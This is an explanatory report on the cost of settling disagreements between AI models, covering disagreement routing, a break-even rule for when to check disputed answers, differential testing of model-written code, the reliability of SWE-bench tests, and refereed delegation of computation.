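# What it costs to settle a disagreement between AI models, from code to clinical judgement

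## What a verdict costs and when checking only the disagreements pays

Two AI models given the same question often return different answers. If the question has a single right answer, at least one of the models is wrong, but the answers alone don't show which. Finding out takes a test, a calculation, a document, an experiment, or a person who knows the subject. The effort required varies enormously between fields. Running a test can show in seconds which of two computer programs works, while checking a disputed research proof can occupy several specialists for days.

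US charities that give money to universities report each grant on a tax return, with a short statement of its purpose in the charity's own words. One such statement reads "Toward the new engineering building". If one language model labeled this grant as money for research and another labeled it as something else, a third model would only add another reading of the same five words. A person could decide between the labels by applying a written definition of research to the text. What the money bought is a separate question, and answering it would take a much more expensive audit of the university.

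In *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), three language models labelled 121,070 distinct grant purposes and disagreed on 20% of them. One option is to accept the labels on which the models agree and send only the others to a person, a policy this report calls disagreement routing. That person would still have about 24,000 texts to read. Whether this is worth doing depends on the settling cost, which is everything needed to get a verdict on one disputed item: money, expert hours, computing, delay, and the work of stating the question so that it can be checked. The settler is whatever gives the verdict, whether a test suite or a professor.

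### Buying labels where a committee splits

The idea of checking only the disagreements is older than language models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a way for a learning program to choose its examples when correct labels are hard to get. The program trains a committee of several learners on the same labelled data. Each learner's rule fits all of that data, but the rules still differ on some unlabelled inputs. The program looks for an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, asks a "teacher" for the true label, adds the labelled example to the data and retrains the committee.

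Their simplest example is a guessing game. A hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and for any number the learner names, the teacher says whether it is higher or lower than the hidden one. Each useful reply narrows the interval where the hidden number can lie. A question outside that interval is wasted, because the earlier replies already determine its answer, while a question in the middle cuts the interval in half. Halving makes the average error fall exponentially with the number of questions, whereas random questions make it fall only in inverse proportion, since more and more of them land outside the shrinking interval. Choosing questions that split a committee is an easy way to find ones near the middle.

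*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) studies a committee of two, which is close to the modern setting. The program draws an unlabelled example and makes two predictions, each from a rule picked at random among those that fit the labels seen so far. It requests the label if the predictions differ and discards the example if they match. It stops after a long enough run of matches. For some classes of problem, the number of unlabelled examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the target error rate, while the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of that inverse. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% then takes about a hundred times as many unlabelled examples but only about twice as many labels.

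These results rely on assumptions that AI models answering real questions don't meet. They assume that the teacher never makes a mistake and that the true rule is one of the candidates from which the committee draws its members. Seung and colleagues also averaged over both the true rule and the learners, so the chance that a learner is wrong equals the chance that two learners differ. Nothing guarantees this equality for two commercial language models. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), an audit that used two model configurations to build a queue of disputed cases, warns that shared training data can produce correlated errors, so agreement may overstate reliability.

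Disagreement routing also has a different purpose from query by committee, which discards the examples on which the committee agrees because training on them would add little. Disagreement routing uses the agreed answers, so it accepts any wrong answer on which the models agree, and checking the disputed items will not catch these shared errors. In Koomullil's human-read sample, all three language models differed from the reference label on 3.8% of texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent.

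### What goes into the price

Somebody first has to notice that two answers really differ. This costs nothing for labels such as "research" and "not research", but free text is harder because two paragraphs can make the same claim in different words, or appear to agree while one of them hedges the point at issue. For *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) paid for two large models to label which answer each of 103,939 chatbot replies asserted. The two labels matched for between 95.7% and 98.4% of replies, depending on the model under test, which left a few percent unresolved.

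The next step is to state the question, which is enough to resolve some disputes. Koomullil's readers worked from a codebook with three labels: the purpose names research, it names something else, or it doesn't settle the matter. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of online content moderation, let the model report two kinds of doubt: the evidence was missing (an ambiguous video frame, say), or the moderation policy didn't cover the case. It proposed sending doubts about evidence to a senior reviewer and gaps in the policy to the people who maintain it. This seems right, because a reviewer who guesses at an unwritten rule settles only one item, and the next is just as unclear.

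How much work a check takes depends on the claim, not only on the field. Yang and colleagues computed the smallest number of clues that refutes each wrong answer to a set of logic puzzles. Within a single puzzle, one clue might refute one wrong claim while another claim needed several clues in combination, up to sixteen in the hardest puzzles. An average for logic puzzles would hide most of this variation. Elsewhere in their material, a wrong fact took one lookup to check, a wrong solution to a set of equations took a substitution, and a claim about contested policy had no check.

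Waiting adds to the cost of a verdict. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical model of work in which AI output is cheap and checking is scarce, ties the cost of verification to the delay before the world gives feedback. In the model, corporate strategy and venture capital are prohibitively expensive to audit because years pass before anyone knows who was right. In the meantime, people either leave the disputed answer unused or use it unchecked.

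Finally, an unreliable verdict needs repeating. Koomullil's three human readers gave the same research-or-not answer on only 77% of the 651 texts, then met to adjudicate the 152 on which they had disagreed. The 651 labels therefore took 1,953 separate readings and 152 joint decisions. The repetition mattered because the choice of reader moved the estimated total of research grants by $3.93 billion, against an adjudicated estimate of $13.49 billion. A verdict also needs repeating when it leaves no usable record. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes how each new reader of a scientific argument has to reconstruct its logic again, work that the author could have reduced once for everybody.

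### A price per check, or a fixed pool of hours

All this assumes that a buyer can always pay for one more check. That is reasonable for computing time but often not for specialists, because a field may have only a few people able to judge a question, and offering more money won't quickly increase their number.

When a specialist's hours are limited, the real cost of a check is the most loss those hours could have prevented elsewhere, which can be several times the fee. For example, a specialist who charges $200 an hour might have ten hours left. One disputed item would take all ten hours, and checking it would prevent an expected loss of $5,000. Ten smaller items would take an hour each and prevent an expected loss of $1,000 each. All eleven are worth their fees, but the specialist has time for only the large item or the ten small ones. Checking the large item would save $5,000 but give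 up the $10,000 that the small ones would save, which is five times its $2,000 fee.

Koomullil tested a policy for choosing which texts to review on such a budget. A text was more likely to be chosen if it had more dollars at stake or a larger predicted error in its machine label, and the policy learned to predict those errors from its own early reviews. With 100 labels, the typical error in the estimated total was 42% lower than when dollars alone guided the choice. The gain nearly vanished under the strongest setting of one tuning parameter. The calculation also counts labels rather than hours, so it leaves out the time taken by the three readings and the adjudication behind each label. The result is still decent evidence that the choice of what to check can matter as much as the amount checked.

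In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, any task whose checking cost exceeds the available budget goes into use without expert oversight, and triage replaces full auditing. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for scientific claims that pile up unresolved because new work appears faster than the community can examine it.

### Is checking easier than answering?

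Much of the optimism about AI oversight is based on the idea that checking a solution takes less skill and time than finding one. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) illustrated this with everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works.

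Wei also listed cases where checking is no easier than answering. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that someone can propose in one line would take years to test. His remedy is to prepare an answer key or a good set of tests, which makes a slow check quick. Most of the work is then done when the question is set and is spread over every later answer, so preparation is very worthwhile for a question that recurs ten thousand times but much less so for a dispute that arises once.

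He also proposed a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If he is right, models will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, so more and more of the remaining disagreements will be on tasks that are hard to check.

But checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Anyone can write a program that obviously stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the product must do the hard work of factoring it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The usual defence is that a checker can refuse submissions that are hard to check and demand the factors along with the product. This works for someone who commissions an answer and can send it back. It helps less when the question is set by circumstances,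 as with a patient's symptoms or a molecule's energy, because nobody can swap it for an easier one.

Confirming a particular flaw is usually far easier than confirming that there are no flaws. If one model claims that a program crashes on a certain input, running the program on that input settles the question, but confirming that it never crashes means accounting for every possible input. Two conflicting answers often point to a specific place to look, which a single unchallenged answer does not.

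Experiments with models as checkers also give mixed results. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task about reading frames, the stretches of a DNA sequence that could code for a protein. The models almost never produced a valid one, but several could still tell valid candidates from invalid ones. With networks of electrical resistors, by contrast, models that failed to work out the network also made systematic mistakes when checking other answers about it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, objects to dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify, comparing it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Within the "hard" group, it matters a good deal whether a verdict is merely expensive, and so justified when enough is at stake, or unreliable no matter how much is spent on it.

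### The break-even rule

The following argument about when to check only the disagreements uses simple arithmetic and a few definitions. It does not come from any of the works cited here.

Let *c* be the cost of settling one item, *L* the loss from using a wrong answer, and *p1* the error rate among answers on which the models agree. For a disputed item, the default answer is the one that would be used without a check, normally that of one chosen model. Let *p2* be the error rate of these default answers. Assume for now that the settler always supplies the right answer.

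Consider a disputed item. Leaving it alone costs *p2* × *L* on average, and checking it costs *c*. Checking is better when *c*/*L* is below *p2*. For an agreed item the comparison is between *p1* × *L* and *c*, so leaving it alone is better when *c*/*L* is above *p1*. Put the two together and disagreement routing beats both checking nothing and checking everything exactly when

*p1* < *c*/*L* < *p2*.

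The share of items in dispute determines how much routing saves, but not whether routing is the best of the three policies.

If a wrong answer costs $1,000, *p1* is 2% and *p2* is 50%, the limits are $20 and $500 per check. The table gives the total cost in this example for 1,000 answers, of which 200 are in dispute.

| Cost of one check | Check nothing | Check only disagreements | Check everything |
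|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $116,000 | $18,000 | $10,000 |
| $20 | $116,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 | $116,000 | $36,000 | $100,000 |
| $500 | $116,000 | $116,000 | $500,000 |
| $600 | $116,000 | $136,000 | $600,000 |

Below $20, checks are so cheap that one should run them on the agreed answers as well, and routing is a false economy: it lets 16 shared errors through to save on checks that cost less than the errors. Above $500, even a disputed answer isn't worth a check, and the sensible course is to use the default and accept that half the disputed items will be wrong. (Or to leave them unanswered, where that is possible and costs less than the loss.)

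The 50% figure isn't entirely arbitrary. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they are equally good, the default is wrong half the time. If one is better, it should be the default, and *p2* drops below 50%, which lowers the price worth paying for a verdict. On questions with many possible answers, both models can be wrong, so *p2* may exceed 50%, but then the settler has to find the right answer rather than choose between two answers.

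### When the settler is wrong

Real settlers sometimes decide wrongly, and the verdict error *r* is the chance that they do. A checked item now costs *c* + *r* × *L*. Both limits fall by *r*, so routing is best when *c*/*L* lies between *p1* − *r* and *p2* − *r*. With *r* = 1% in the example, that means *c* between $10 and $490.

At *r* = 5%, the upper limit is $450 but the lower limit has dropped below zero, so checking the agreed answers would do harm even if it were free. The 800 agreed answers contain 16 errors, and a settler with a 5% error rate who overrode them would leave 40. Once *r* reaches *p2*, no check is worth having at any price.

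Treating *r* as one number is a simplification that probably makes checking only the disagreements look better than it is. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses differences among a model's own reasoning traces to look for posts on which human annotators disagree about hate speech. To the extent that such signals work, a person settling disagreements is least reliable on the disputed items. If that person were always right on agreed items but wrong on 20% of disputed ones, the range in the example would shrink to between $20 and $300.

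Having another model settle the disagreement doesn't avoid the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge solutions to problems with known answers. The judges recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, and they caught fewer of the errors that stronger models made. All of these judges have since been superseded, and newer ones are surely better, but the models they have to check have surely improved too.

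### Chow's rule, and why the two error rates need measuring

The comparison of *c*/*L* with an error rate has a long history. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the study of classifiers that can decline to answer back to 1970 work by Chow and by Hellman. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs *c*, the classifier should answer only when the probability of its most likely class exceeds 1 − *c*. At *c* = 0.2 the threshold is 80%, so the classifier should answer whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

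If "refuse" means "send to the settler", this is the break-even rule with *L* set to 1. Chow's version uses a separate probability for each item, whereas disagreement routing sorts items into two groups and uses each group's average error rate. Disagreement routing is cruder, but it doesn't need the models' probabilities to be well calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

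Prices from a working business show how demanding the rule can be. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error, using reviewers' time and pay on one side and the projected loss of customers on the other. By the break-even rule, only a group of answers with an error rate above 64% would then deserve review. Two equally good models that split on a yes-or-no question don't get there. (Their own cost formula, as printed, favours review more, because it charges the full loss for a trusted error and also deducts that loss for a caught one, which halves the threshold to 32%.)

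Some signals also fail to separate good answers from bad. *CreateScore* (2026) reports on a system for screening job applications that sent some of a local model's decisions onward for a second judgement. The local model differed from the reference on 16.2% of the decisions it passed on and 19.4% of those it kept. Because *p2* is no higher than *p1*, routing is not the best policy at any price. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) reports a more useful signal in labelling for online retail. Its default model was wrong on about 60% of the items it sent to people and on 20% to 24% of the answers it accepted. Routing is the best policy there over a wide range of checking costs, but the lower limit is high. If a check cost less than a fifth of the loss from an error, reviewing everything would be better.

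Settling disputes provides evidence about *p2* but not about *p1*, because the agreed answers never go to the settler. Estimating *p1* requires a separate audit of a random sample of agreed answers, and low error rates need large samples. If 150 agreed answers all turn out to be correct, the true error rate could still be about 2% (the usual 95% bound). At $100 a check, that audit costs $15,000.

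Running a second model and comparing the answers also costs money, *s* per item, and here the share of disputed items, *d*, does matter. Routing beats checking everything only if *s* < (1 − *d*)(*c* − *p1* × *L*). *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives nearly the same condition for a cheap screening step before a language model's review, but leaves out the loss from errors that slip through. In the worked example, at $100 a check, the second model and the comparison could cost up to $64 per item before routing lost its advantage. Model answers usually cost far less than that. Problems arise when checks are nearly as cheap as the answers, or when disputes are rare. Seung and colleagues noted of their own method that the time needed to find a disagreement grows as the learners' error shrinks.

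*L* can also vary between items, which is the best reason not to apply routing mechanically. In Koomullil's data, 45,082 grant records worth $13.9 billion list only the word "Education" as their purpose. All the models labelled it "not research", so a strict routing policy would never have sent it to a person. With that much money on one label, *c*/*L* is practically zero, far below any plausible *p1*, so the word deserves a human reading however firmly the models agree. The three human readers did read it, and they agreed with the models.

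## Code: running two programs until their outputs differ

Disagreements about code are among the easiest to expose. Two programs written for the same task can look nothing alike, but a computer can run both on the same input in a fraction of a second and compare the outputs. Software engineers call this differential testing, and they use it on compilers and database systems, often because nobody has a list of correct outputs to test against. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* that programs meant to do the same job should return the same output, so when they don't, at least one probably has a bug. An input that makes two programs return different outputs is called a distinguishing input.

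Finding such an input is usually much cheaper than deciding which of the two outputs is right.

### The second largest element of [5, 5, 3]

Suppose someone asks two models for a function that will "return the second largest element" of a list. The first model's program sorts the list from high to low and returns the second item. The second model's program removes duplicates and then does the same. A script generates short lists, runs both programs on each one and compares the results.

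| Input | Sort, then take the second item | Remove duplicates first |
|---|---|---|
| [7, 4, 2] | 4 | 4 |
| [5, 3, 3] | 3 | 3 |
| [5, 5, 3] | 5 | 3 |
| [5, 5] | 5 | crash |

The programs differ only when the largest value occurs more than once. How soon the script finds such a list depends on the range it draws numbers from. If it draws three whole numbers at random between 1 and 10, about one list in seven has a tie at the top. Between 1 and 1,000, about one list in 670 does, and a computer still finds one almost at once. If the numbers range over billions, the script will almost never produce a tie, and the two programs will look identical.

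Once the script reaches [5, 5, 3], the conflict is plain, and running the programs a million more times adds nothing. Each program does what its code says. The instruction allows either reading, so the verdict has to come from the person who wrote it, or from something else that person wrote, such as an example with a duplicate in it. The distinguishing input at least makes the question easy to ask: anyone can say whether [5, 5, 3] should give 5 or 3 without knowing how to program. One answer then covers every longer list with a tie at the top. (If the answer is 3, somebody still has to decide what [5, 5] should give.)

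Some conflicts can be settled without the author. If a third program returned 2 for [7, 4, 2], anybody could reject it on sight, because no reading of the instruction would allow that output. The effort needed to settle a disagreement about code therefore ranges from almost none to a conversation with the author, who may be busy or may have left the company.

### Searching for the input

Random inputs are a poor way to find rare conflicts. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) instead describes ProbeGen, a system that shows a language model the source code of two programs and asks for inputs on which they will behave differently. ProbeGen runs both programs on the suggested inputs. If the outputs match, it shows the model the results and asks again. This is easier than writing a normal test because the model doesn't have to supply the correct output.

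The search makes three first attempts, follows each with two more, and then extends each of those six with two further attempts, one after the other. That takes at most 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 model calls for a pair of programs, since the search stops following a branch as soon as it finds a difference there. Allamanis and Yin compared several search patterns and chose this one, which branches most at the start. With Gemini Flash 2.0, a fairly cheap model, it could reach a 90% chance of success for about a quarter of the cost of a search that branched equally at every level.

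One study compared about 10,000 model-written Python programs with reference solutions. Of the programs that had passed the benchmark's own tests, roughly 43% gave a different output from the reference on at least one input the search found. Many of these differences didn't matter, such as those that appeared only when a number of students was negative, or when a task asked for a list of positions without specifying the order. A further model call, given each task, filtered out such cases, which lowered the figure to 24.3%. Two people then checked a sample of the remaining differences by hand and found that 77.1% were real violations of the task, so the final estimate was 18.7%.

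Fewer than half of the differences found by running the programs therefore held up when checked against the specification. Even the human readers didn't always agree. In one disputed case, two programs counted how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case, and gave different counts for some Greek text because the letter sigma has two lower-case forms. Allamanis and Yin note that this difference might not matter in a student exercise but could matter in software used around the world.

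ProbeGen also needs programs that always give the same output for the same input, and outputs that a computer can compare. Its 21 model calls cost much more than running an existing test suite, so Allamanis and Yin suggest using it only on programs that have passed the existing tests. A failed search doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. In 5.9% of the cases that both methods could handle, the unit tests caught a fault that ProbeGen missed. "Agreement" therefore means only that nobody has found a distinguishing input yet, and the safety of disagreement routing depends on how thorough the search was.

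### Letting the candidates vote

With more than two programs, one can pick the answer that most of them give. DiffCodeGen, a system by He and colleagues, has one model write 18 programs. It then fuzzes for a minute, feeding a program a stream of altered inputs and keeping those that reach parts of the code no earlier input reached. It runs all 18 programs on the inputs it kept, splits the programs into two groups by how often their outputs match, and returns the most typical member of the larger group. Once the programs are written, it uses no model except for a small call sometimes needed to set up the fuzzing.

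The method raised the share of tasks solved by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark version. GPT-4o mini went from 40.9% to 54.4%, while GPT-5 nano, which had less room to improve, went from 88.5% to 91.2%. The method's main advantage is that it needs less time and fewer input tokens (the word fragments that models read) than a rival method that asks a model to invent inputs and compare the candidates. A run with GPT-4o mini took 22 minutes instead of 9.9 hours. With a small model on local hardware, the input was 1.1 million tokens instead of 27.2 million.

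He and colleagues also tried having a model choose between candidate programs after seeing how their outputs differed. This clearly helped when the weakest of three models had written the programs. For the two stronger models, no judge improved on the simple grouping by as much as one point, even though the prompted judges used between 14 and 100 million extra input and output tokens.

A vote does not settle what the specification leaves open. If 14 of 18 programs sort the list and take the second item, the method returns 5 for [5, 5, 3], whatever the author wanted. He and colleagues name ambiguity as one of two ways in which the method can fail, and the other is a mistake that most candidates share. Their figures give a rough idea of how common this is. With GPT-4.1 nano, the larger group contained at least 90% of the candidates on 293 of 511 tasks, but the chosen program was right on only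 54.4% of all tasks, or about 278. Even if every one of those successes fell among the 293, at least 15 of the lopsided votes would have picked a wrong program, and the true number is surely higher. (The method always forces a split into two groups, so members of the same group don't necessarily behave identically. This isn't a clean measure of shared errors.)

Voting helped less in Allamanis and Yin's experiments. Choosing from the largest group of programs that behaved the same way raised the success rate from 40.6% to 44.6%, and the gain disappeared when they left out the step that discards unimportant differences. They took this as a sign that correct programs often don't form one dominant group.

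A more cautious approach is to treat every verdict as uncertain. When two programs give different outputs for the same input, Silva and Perera's *BACE* (2026) turns that input into two tests, each with one program's output as the expected answer. At least one of the tests must be wrong, but it is unclear which. The system gives every program and every generated test a 20% starting probability of being correct and updates these probabilities as it runs the programs against the tests.

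Let *b* be the probability that a test is valid. When a program passes that test, the system multiplies the odds that the program is correct by

(*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)) / (0.2*b* + 0.25(1 − *b*)).

The 0.1 is the assumed chance that a correct program passes a wrong test. The 0.2 and 0.25 are the chances that an incorrect program passes a valid test and a wrong one. If *b* is 80%, the odds rise by a factor of 3.9, which takes a program from 20% to 49%. If *b* is 20%, the factor is only 1.17 and the program ends up at 23%. (The method can also shrink these steps, to avoid settling too early.)

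This arrangement alone could still end up favoring whatever most of the programs happen to do. To prevent this, the system treats the worked examples in the task statement, usually one to three, as certainly correct and rules out any program that fails one. These examples bring the task author's intention into the process. If the request for the second largest element had included the example that [5, 5, 3] gives 3, the first program would fail. If all the examples used distinct numbers, both programs would survive, and the system would have no reliable way to choose between them.

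Silva and Perera tested the method on 80 programming problems, with ten rounds of revision and up to 15 programs at a time. The open model GPT-OSS-120b solved 57.5% of the problems in a single attempt and 72.5% with the full method. The best competing method reached 67.5%, but results varied enough between runs that I consider the five-point gap weak evidence of a real difference.

AgentCoder, another competitor, treats the tests it generates as correct and rewrites programs until they pass. With the same model, it solved 52.1%, fewer than the single attempt without tests, although the difference was about as large as the variation between its runs. Silva and Perera attribute the lower score to wrong tests, which led AgentCoder to rewrite programs that were already correct.

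### An older program as the reference

Sometimes a correct program already exists. When a company moves its database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, the new code should do what the old code did. If two versions of the new code give different outputs, running the original on the same input usually shows which output is correct, without anyone having to ask an author.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on code translated by AI. Of 216 translated units compared with a real Oracle database, only 108 were shown to be correct. Not all of the rest were proven wrong, but the result shows that installing without an error message is weak evidence that a translation is correct, because code can load and run without errors and still return the wrong rows.

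Having a model read both versions and judge whether they meant the same thing was a poor substitute for running them. When Grynets and colleagues repeated the question at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the model changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items. In one of their experiments, 1,802 calls to judge models cost more than twice as much as translating the files. If the old database is no longer available to run, a second translation by a different model can still help. If the two translations return different rows for the same input, at least one of them contains an error that installing it did not reveal.

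### How often tests decide wrongly

Most working programmers don't have a reference program, so they usually settle disputes with a test suite. Much of the evidence on how reliable such suites are comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that give a model a code repository and a description of a real problem, usually from GitHub. The model writes a patch, meaning a change to the code, which must pass hidden tests. Human developers wrote those tests alongside their original fix to confirm that it worked, not to judge every possible fix.

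The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened for quality, let a good deal of wrong code through. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened these tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026). They looked for code near each fix that the original tests never ran, and had a model write subtly wrong patches that still passed, then added tests to catch those patches. Thirty leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.78%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

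In one task, the program had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so it didn't catch 25 patches that would fail if somebody set the password as a number. The new test uses a number. Someone could defend the 25 patches by arguing that the new test is too strict, because the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, at least as Yu and colleagues summarize it. So the argument about the second largest element of [5, 5, 3] may also apply to some of the 19.78%.

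An earlier project, *UTBoost* by Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), generated better tests at an average cost of $1.60 per task, or about $800 for a set of 500. Running them took 300 hours on cloud servers. Two people with experience in software testing then reviewed every case in which a patch and the reference fix behaved differently, to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

Tests also reject correct code. One SWE-bench Verified task is to fix a date form that crashes when somebody enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the task description, so a patch that stops the crash in another sensible way fails. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two models from different companies to look for such overspecified tests. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public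 tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro.

On tasks whose status was already fairly clear from earlier human reviews and results, the two judges together caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. One of the models alone wrongly flagged 18% of the good ones, but the other did exactly as well alone as the pair did, so on these tasks using both only protected against picking the worse judge. These clear cases are probably easier than the typical task. The 4% comes from SWE-bench Verified alone, so the figure for SWE-bench Pro is less certain.

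Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% now passed. Passing a looser test doesn't prove that a patch is correct. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. The difference is still large enough to suggest that many of the rejected patches were correct.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit published in July 2026, found similar problems in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a human researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). A task counted as broken if its tests were too strict or too weak, or if its instructions were misleading. Five engineers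 reviewed each flagged task, so it took about 1,430 reviews to check whether the tests could be trusted to settle a disagreement. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

The objection to all these audits is that they rest on someone's opinion of what a task requires. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), partly addresses this. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. To show that a test was too strict, a model had to write a fix that followed the issue but failed the test. To show that an accepted patch was wrong, they needed a script, in effect a distinguishing input, on which the patch behaved differently from both the original code and the reference fix.

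By that standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that rejected a reasonable fix, and 26.1% of 1,854 accepted patches were wrong. Nobody had screened these tasks as carefully as those in SWE-bench Verified, so higher rates are to be expected. Even after running the code, a model still had to judge whether a rejected fix was reasonable. Two people reviewed 15 of the patches judged wrong in the audit; one agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12.

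These rates only set an upper limit on how often tests pick the wrong patch in a dispute. If one patch is right and the other wrong, the tests pick the wrong one only when the same suite rejects the right patch and accepts the wrong one, which can't happen more often than either fault alone. It is probably more common for both patches to pass or both to fail, which leaves the dispute unsettled.

A test suite is more dangerous when it overrules answers on which the models agree. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading systems solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all of them solved. A test that all 30 systems fail is at least as suspect as the systems. This fits the break-even rule, which implies that a fallible method of settling disagreements can be well worth using on disputed answers and still do harm on agreed ones.

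### What the tests leave to maintainers

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, may reject a patch that passes every test, because they also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program alone. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches written by AI.

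Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests, which are proposals to add a patch to a project, from five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR used that rate as the baseline, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, failure to fix the problem at all.

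The study probably overstates how often such patches are useless, because a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and the models had one attempt. The models are also old by now, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the complaints about quality. Three projects are not many. But the 68% is interesting in its own right. It means that maintainers turned down about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so the expert who gives the final verdict is a noisy settler too. (Some of that noise may come from the set-up, since the issues were old and the reviewers couldn't run the usual automatic checks.)

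METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would accept. This rate is lower than the 23% from Aggarwal and Hu, but the sample is small, and one would expect a lower rate if "correct" means "ready to merge", because a maintainer can refuse a working patch that is badly written.

When two models disagree about how to fix a bug, running the tests may narrow the dispute without settling it. If both patches pass and behave alike, someone still has to decide which one the project's maintainers would prefer to keep for the next ten years. No test input can answer that, and the few people who can are busy with other work.

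### Disputes over one long computation

Two parties may also run the same program on the same data and report different results, perhaps because one of them skipped some of the work. Running the program a third time would settle the dispute but could take as much computation as the original job. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how a referee with very little computing power can settle it by checking a tiny part of the work, a method known as refereed delegation.

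Suppose a computation takes a billion steps, and both parties start with the same memory contents but finish with different ones. There must be a step where their memories matched before it and differed after it. To find one, the referee asks each party for a hash of its memory after 500 million steps. A hash is a short string computed from data, designed so that it is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. If the hashes match, there is a step where they diverged in the second half. If not, there is one in the first half. The referee then asks for hashes at the middle of that half, and so on.

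Each question halves the part of the computation still in dispute. Thirty questions are enough for a billion steps, because 2 to the power of 30 is slightly more than a billion. The referee then carries out the one remaining step and sees which party got it wrong. A computation twice as long needs only one more question. Canetti and colleagues' method guarantees the right answer as long as at least one party is honest, and they built a working version for ordinary Windows programs.

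*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to training and running AI models, where a customer may rent computing from companies it has no reason to trust. The referee finds the training step where two providers' results diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power of running the model. The providers save fingerprints at intervals and rerun only the disputed stretch. With 20 saved points at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, they repeat about 1%, but the saved data for a model with eight billion parameters then takes several terabytes.

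The harder problem is that honest providers can get different results. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and different chips use different orders. The referee would therefore keep finding disputes between providers who had both done the job properly. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that forces the same order on all hardware. It made a small Llama model about 60% slower on one type of chip. The customer also has to pay at least two providers, but the total stays below ten times the cost of running the program once, whereas a cryptographic proof of the same work costs around 10,000 times as much.

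If every provider is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, and if they all return the same wrong result, no dispute arises. This is another case of shared error, caused here by dishonesty or a common fault rather than similar training.

Refereed delegation also needs a computation that both parties can replay exactly. They can do this if they are two companies running the same model on the same prompt with the same random choices, or if they have a proof that a proof checker can read. Two different models that give different answers to a medical question never followed a common sequence of steps, so a referee has nothing to search. Refereed delegation wouldn't settle the disagreement over the second largest element either, because a referee could confirm only that one program returns 5 for [5, 5, 3] and the other returns 3, which nobody had doubted.

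## Formal mathematics: a cheap check after a costly translation

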